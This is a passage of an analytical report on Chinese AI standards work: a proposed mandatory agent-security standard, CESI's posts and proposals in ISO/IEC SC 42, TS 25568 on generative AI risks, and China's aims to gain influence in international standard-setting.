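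The argument about immaturity is stronger. Zhao Jingwu, a legal scholar who supports governing agents' security, accepts that their technology, business models and division of labour are not yet settled. Ao Li, a vice president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, says that connections between different companies' agents are still in technical trials. Cui (2026) quotes him in *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约* on a voluntary pact that his academy, Huawei, Tencent and others launched in November. The pact includes many of the same protections, including monitoring and automatic cut-offs, but has no legal force.

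Supporters of binding rules reply that the danger is already here. Yi argues that the timing is right because the risks have spread from what AI writes to what it does, and that the standard leaves reasonable room for innovation. The article also praises China Mobile's technical leadership at length, so it is hardly neutral. Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of MIIT, made a more detailed case in July, warning that an agent might not do what people intended and that responsibility was unclear when agents signed contracts or made payments. Lai and Huang (2026), in *筑牢智能体发展安全防线*, report that he wants safety rules soon, with agents graded by risk.

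Zhao Zhiguo's approach seems the better one, since an agent that summarises emails needs less supervision than one that moves money. The proposed standard already partly follows it by requiring human involvement in high-risk operations. Its other main requirements, such as logs, limited permissions and a way to shut the agent down, would probably stay useful even if the technology changed a great deal.

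In the latest confirmed step, SAC approved the project in July 2026 under plan number 20263116-Q-252. Under the usual timetable for mandatory standards, the drafters have until about July 2028 to submit a text for approval, or up to a year longer with an extension. They may need to finish sooner, because a new national plan for digital development, reported by Zhao Jingwu on 4 December, calls for better assessment and filing of agents. If the CAC sets up a system for this before the standard is ready, it will need another way to judge which agents are safe.

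## CESI's people in international AI standards

Many international AI standards come from ISO/IEC SC 42, a joint committee of the global standards bodies ISO and IEC. Its Chinese counterpart is called SC42. In July 2025 the international committee had 48 voting member countries and 24 observers. The American standards body ANSI runs its secretariat, so CESI doesn't have the position there that it has in China's committees. CESI's staff work through smaller posts and through proposals that other countries can reject.

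### What the posts allow

A convenor chairs one of SC 42's working groups, where experts write the drafts. The convenor plans the meetings, steers the discussion and judges when the experts agree enough to move on. A secretary handles the group's documents and meetings. A project editor puts the agreed changes into the text of one standard and probably has the most influence on its wording.

National votes limit all three. In October 2024, WG2, the data working group, recommended a standard for describing machine learning models, with Wanzhong Ma of China as editor. SC 42's plenary meeting agreed to put the project to a twelve-week ballot of member countries. Britain and the United States objected and seven countries abstained, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). The project still went ahead and is now called ISO/IEC 25623.

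Those objections weren't necessarily about China, because at the same meeting both countries also opposed ballots on two projects with Indian editors. But the case shows that a Chinese proposal can get past early American and British resistance if enough other countries support it.

Countries vote again on later drafts. China has one vote, like every other full member, and SAC holds the membership. CESI leads the domestic working group that manages China's side of the work, according to SESEC's *Brief introduction to the Basic Standards Working Group*, so CESI's staff can help prepare SAC's positions.

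### Who holds them

According to SESEC, Chinese experts were the convenors of WG2 and WG5 (computational approaches) in December 2025, and also held the post of WG5 secretary. Only the WG5 posts are known to belong to CESI.

| Post | Holder | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| WG5 convenor | Ning Sun (November 2024) | CESI |
| WG5 secretary | Name unconfirmed | CESI (July 2025) |
| WG2 convenor | Name unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
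| Editor, controllability of AI systems (TS 8200) | Xiaoqi Cao (October 2024) | Unconfirmed |
| Editor, knowledge engineering (ISO/IEC 5392) | Ruiqi Li (October 2024) | Unconfirmed |
| Proposed editor, model descriptions (ISO/IEC 25623) | Wanzhong Ma (October 2024) | Unconfirmed |

Sun's affiliation with CESI is inferred from several sources. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), SC 42's parent committee, lists Sun as WG5's convenor and former secretary, but gives only a country, not an employer. CESI stated in July 2025 that its own experts held both WG5 posts, and a Sun Ning was the contact for CESI's domestic working group. Whether Sun is still convenor in late 2026 is unconfirmed.

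David Boyd, an American, was the convenor of WG2 in November 2024. CESI's July 2025 slides mentioned only the WG5 convenorship, so China probably gained the WG2 convenorship in the following months. The new convenor could come from CESI, a company or a university. CESI has an interest in the post either way because, according to SESEC's *TC609 Advances China's New National Data Standards*, it runs the secretariat of TC609, the national data committee that mirrors WG2. SESEC's *SAC/TC609 (Data) Announced Key Tasks for 2026* lists placing Chinese experts in key posts and applying to host international meetings among TC609's plans for the year.

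CESI also helps represent China one level higher, in ISO/IEC JTC 1. Vice president Fan Kefeng led 29 Chinese experts at JTC 1's meeting in Chengdu in November 2025, according to SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025*. They won a new group on neuromorphic computing (computers modelled on the brain), with a Chinese convenor. China also chairs a committee on brain-computer interfaces, but it couldn't settle that committee's scope alone. Japan, the United States and Britain questioned the scope, and the committee now has a group to clarify it.

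### How many standards China leads

CESI's July 2025 slides compare the main powers in SC 42, which had 81 standards in its programme:

| | Standards led | Registered experts |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 31 | Over 300 |
| China | 9 | Over 100 |
| United States | 8 | Over 400 |

By December 2025, China led work on 11 international AI standards, six of which had been published. Four of those six cover subjects in WG5's field, such as measuring how accurately a model classifies things. China has therefore led most in the field where it holds the convenorship, though its experts may have sought that post because they were already strong there.

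In November 2026, Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reported a much larger figure from SAMR, which said China had led the development of 78 international AI standards. Of these, 29 are general and 49 apply to particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing. The total covers many committees besides SC 42, so it doesn't mean that China's role in SC 42 grew sevenfold in a year.

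Even the count of 78 seems to leave out a large group. CESI credited China with leading 96 of 100 standards on AI in multimedia at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. China is far stronger there than in SC 42, where European countries lead more than three times as many standards as China does.

### The July 2025 work report

Yang Xudong, then CESI's president, presented the *National AI Standardization Work Report* in Beijing on 8 July 2025. He spoke on behalf of the National AI Standardization General Group, which has coordinated China's AI standards since 2018, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC28/SC42 AI Standards Week in 2025*. His slides are therefore much better evidence of an official position than of his own views.

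The first part describes what other governments are doing, and its main point is that the world's attention is moving from safety regulation to innovation. CESI says the EU is considering "easing" its AI rules to speed up investment, and cites a European plan to mobilise 200 billion euros. But it also says the EU AI Act has a "Brussels effect", meaning that European rules influence companies and governments elsewhere, and sets out the Act's timetable for standards and certification.

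The slides treat the 2025 Paris AI summit in the same way. CESI found that the tone of the summit's declaration had shifted from safety to innovation, and noted that the United States and Britain refused to sign it. It also listed points from a speech by US vice president JD Vance, including his complaint that excessive European regulation held back AI. CESI uses the phrase "excessive regulation" in its own description of the change of mood in Europe.

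At the end, under "Next Steps", CESI says it wants to attract more experts to WG5, submit more proposals, follow the international groups on data and trustworthiness more closely, and update China's own system of standards more flexibly. It also plans a national set of AI benchmarks called Qiusuo and wants new standards on subjects including security, large models, agents and robots. It does not recommend that China regulate less.

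Elsewhere in the slides, CESI says standards on ethics and safety are urgently needed, and lists 21 Chinese ones, many of them only proposals. It also summarises a study of AI ethics reviews that compares strict European rules with light American ones and proposes graded rules for China.

CESI is more forceful about competition. It wants China to go from "following to leading" in AI agents, and presents compatibility standards as an answer to the "ecosystem monopoly" of Nvidia chips and American software. This fits with Yang Lei's argument, made that December, for a domestic industry.

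The list of standards that China's SC42 keeps is long partly because it includes unpublished ones. Yang Xudong counted 25 published sector standards, 127 in development and 45 at the research stage. These add up to the 197 on the list that July, so most of the sector standards on it were still unpublished.

### Forums in Shanghai

CESI often organises international events, but accounts of them rarely quote its staff. It co-organised the standards forum at the World AI Conference on 26 July 2025, where it launched its initiative on agent protocols. SESEC reports speeches there by three Chinese officials, none from CESI. MIIT vice minister Shan Zhongde called for an "open, transparent, and inclusive" international system, SAC's Xiao Han wanted closer alignment with international standards, and Zhang Ying of the Shanghai government promised more pilot testing of standards.

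Sebastian Hallensleben gave the most useful speech for understanding the limits of that alignment. He chairs CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the European committee that writes standards to support the EU AI Act. He said ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for how organisations manage AI, doesn't fit EU compliance because its treatment of risk and its regulatory focus differ from Europe's. An international standard is easier to adopt when a country's main AI rules don't depend on it. China's SC42 has adopted ISO/IEC 42001, as SESEC reported that month.

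Liu Xiangang, then a CESI vice president, joined a panel at the Hongqiao forum on 5 November 2025 with speakers from the phone maker OPPO, Britain's standards body and another Chinese institute. The panel said standards on AI safety, privacy and trustworthiness were at an early stage. It suggested starting standards work during research and development, using AI to help write standards, and choosing shorter procedures such as technical specifications. The forum's briefing combines the speakers' remarks, so Liu may have disagreed with some of these points.

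The 2026 World AI Conference is also a poor source for the views of individual CESI staff. At its standards forum on 17 July, experts began drafting global guidelines on AI in industrial robots and machines. China Daily's *Global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence drafting begins at 2026 World AI* (2026) reports speeches by a UN envoy and a member of a UN scientific panel, but none by anyone from CESI.

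Hallensleben returned that year and met people from CESI and China's SC42. CEN-CENELEC reported that they discussed each other's regulations and possible cooperation on governance and testing, but it announced no joint project. Testing may be the easier place to start, because engineers can agree on how to measure a model's error rate even if their governments disagree about what the model may output. Hallensleben took a similar approach in his speech, calling for measurable quality and indicators for particular uses.

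### Guidance on generative AI risks

ISO/IEC TS 25568 is the clearest example of China leading international work on AI safety. It will give guidance on where the risks of generative AI come from, who faces them at each stage of a system's life, and how to analyse and control them. As a technical specification, it has a lower status than a full international standard, which suits a subject that is changing quickly.

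SAC submitted the proposal form for ISO's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* in April 2024. On 30 October, member countries began voting on whether to start the project, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC NP TS 25568*, and work began in February 2025. A committee draft went to member countries on 8 May 2026, according to *ISO/IEC CD TS 25568*, a page from Serbia's standards institute, ISS. ISO still listed the project at that stage in June, and publication is unconfirmed.

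China leads the project, and DIN's *Information technology* shows that WG3, the group on trustworthiness, handles it. WG3's convenor until the end of 2027 is David Filip of Ireland, so Chinese experts have to persuade a group with a foreign chair, and then enough national bodies, to accept their text.

The matching Chinese standard, an Alibaba Cloud proposal that China's SC42 discussed in December 2025, borrows the framework of TS 25568 but has different constraints. Its main drafters also contribute to TS 25568, but they expected the Chinese version to differ too much to count as a direct adoption or even a modified one, which allows some differences from the original.

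Chinese law probably explains much of the gap. GB/T 45654 already requires developers to test for violations of "core socialist values", and few other countries would accept that as an international risk category. But the drafters don't give this reason in SESEC's account, and some changes may be ordinary technical ones.

SAMR describes the international guidance as the first international standards proposal on governing generative AI, and presents it as a basis for global consensus. That consensus may be fairly limited if the country that proposed the document needs a substantially different version at home. A shared framework would still let a company organise its risk work once and add each country's requirements, but the company couldn't assume that following TS 25568 would satisfy the Chinese standard.

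### China's aims

Foreign analysts have long seen this work as a bid for influence. In April 2018 CESI vice president Sun Wenlong led a large Chinese delegation to SC 42's first meeting, in Beijing. Ding and colleagues linked this to China's wish for a "right to speak" on global rules, which they traced partly to regret that China had little say in the rules of the early internet. They also saw commercial motives, such as patent royalties, and worried that SC 42's broad remit could let government-backed institutes shape ethical norms at the expense of independent civil society groups.

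SESEC similarly concluded in December 2025 that China uses AI standards both to build a self-reliant industry and to keep international standards compatible with its own path.

CESI is open about much of China's effort to gain influence. Its July 2025 slides summarize China's strategy as promoting industrial security and development, and gaining "the right to shape the international discourse". That month, China's SC42 planned to turn Chinese standards into international ones and to take leading roles in AI governance, trustworthiness and data. It also wanted other countries to adopt its benchmarks, including tests for artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities).

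The same plans include adopting suitable international standards and making Chinese standards more compatible with them. By November 2025, China had also issued foreign-language versions of 43 national AI standards, which should help foreign companies follow its rules. SAMR describes China's international standards as "global public goods". These aims can be sincere and still serve Chinese interests, because an exporter benefits from a common standard, especially one its own engineers wrote. The United States and Europe have similar incentives.

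The 2018 worry about ethics has come true only in part. China's convenors lead work on data and computation, and most of the standards it has led are technical. The main exceptions are TS 25568 and TS 8200, on keeping automated AI systems under control.

That could change after 2027, when Filip's term at WG3 ends. The convenor of WG1, which handles management standards, also finishes that year, as does SC 42's chair, Wael Diab, according to ISO. Diab was a senior director at Huawei in 2018, early in his time as chair, although the committee lists him under the United States. If China still wants to lead on governance and trustworthiness, it will probably compete for at least one of these posts.
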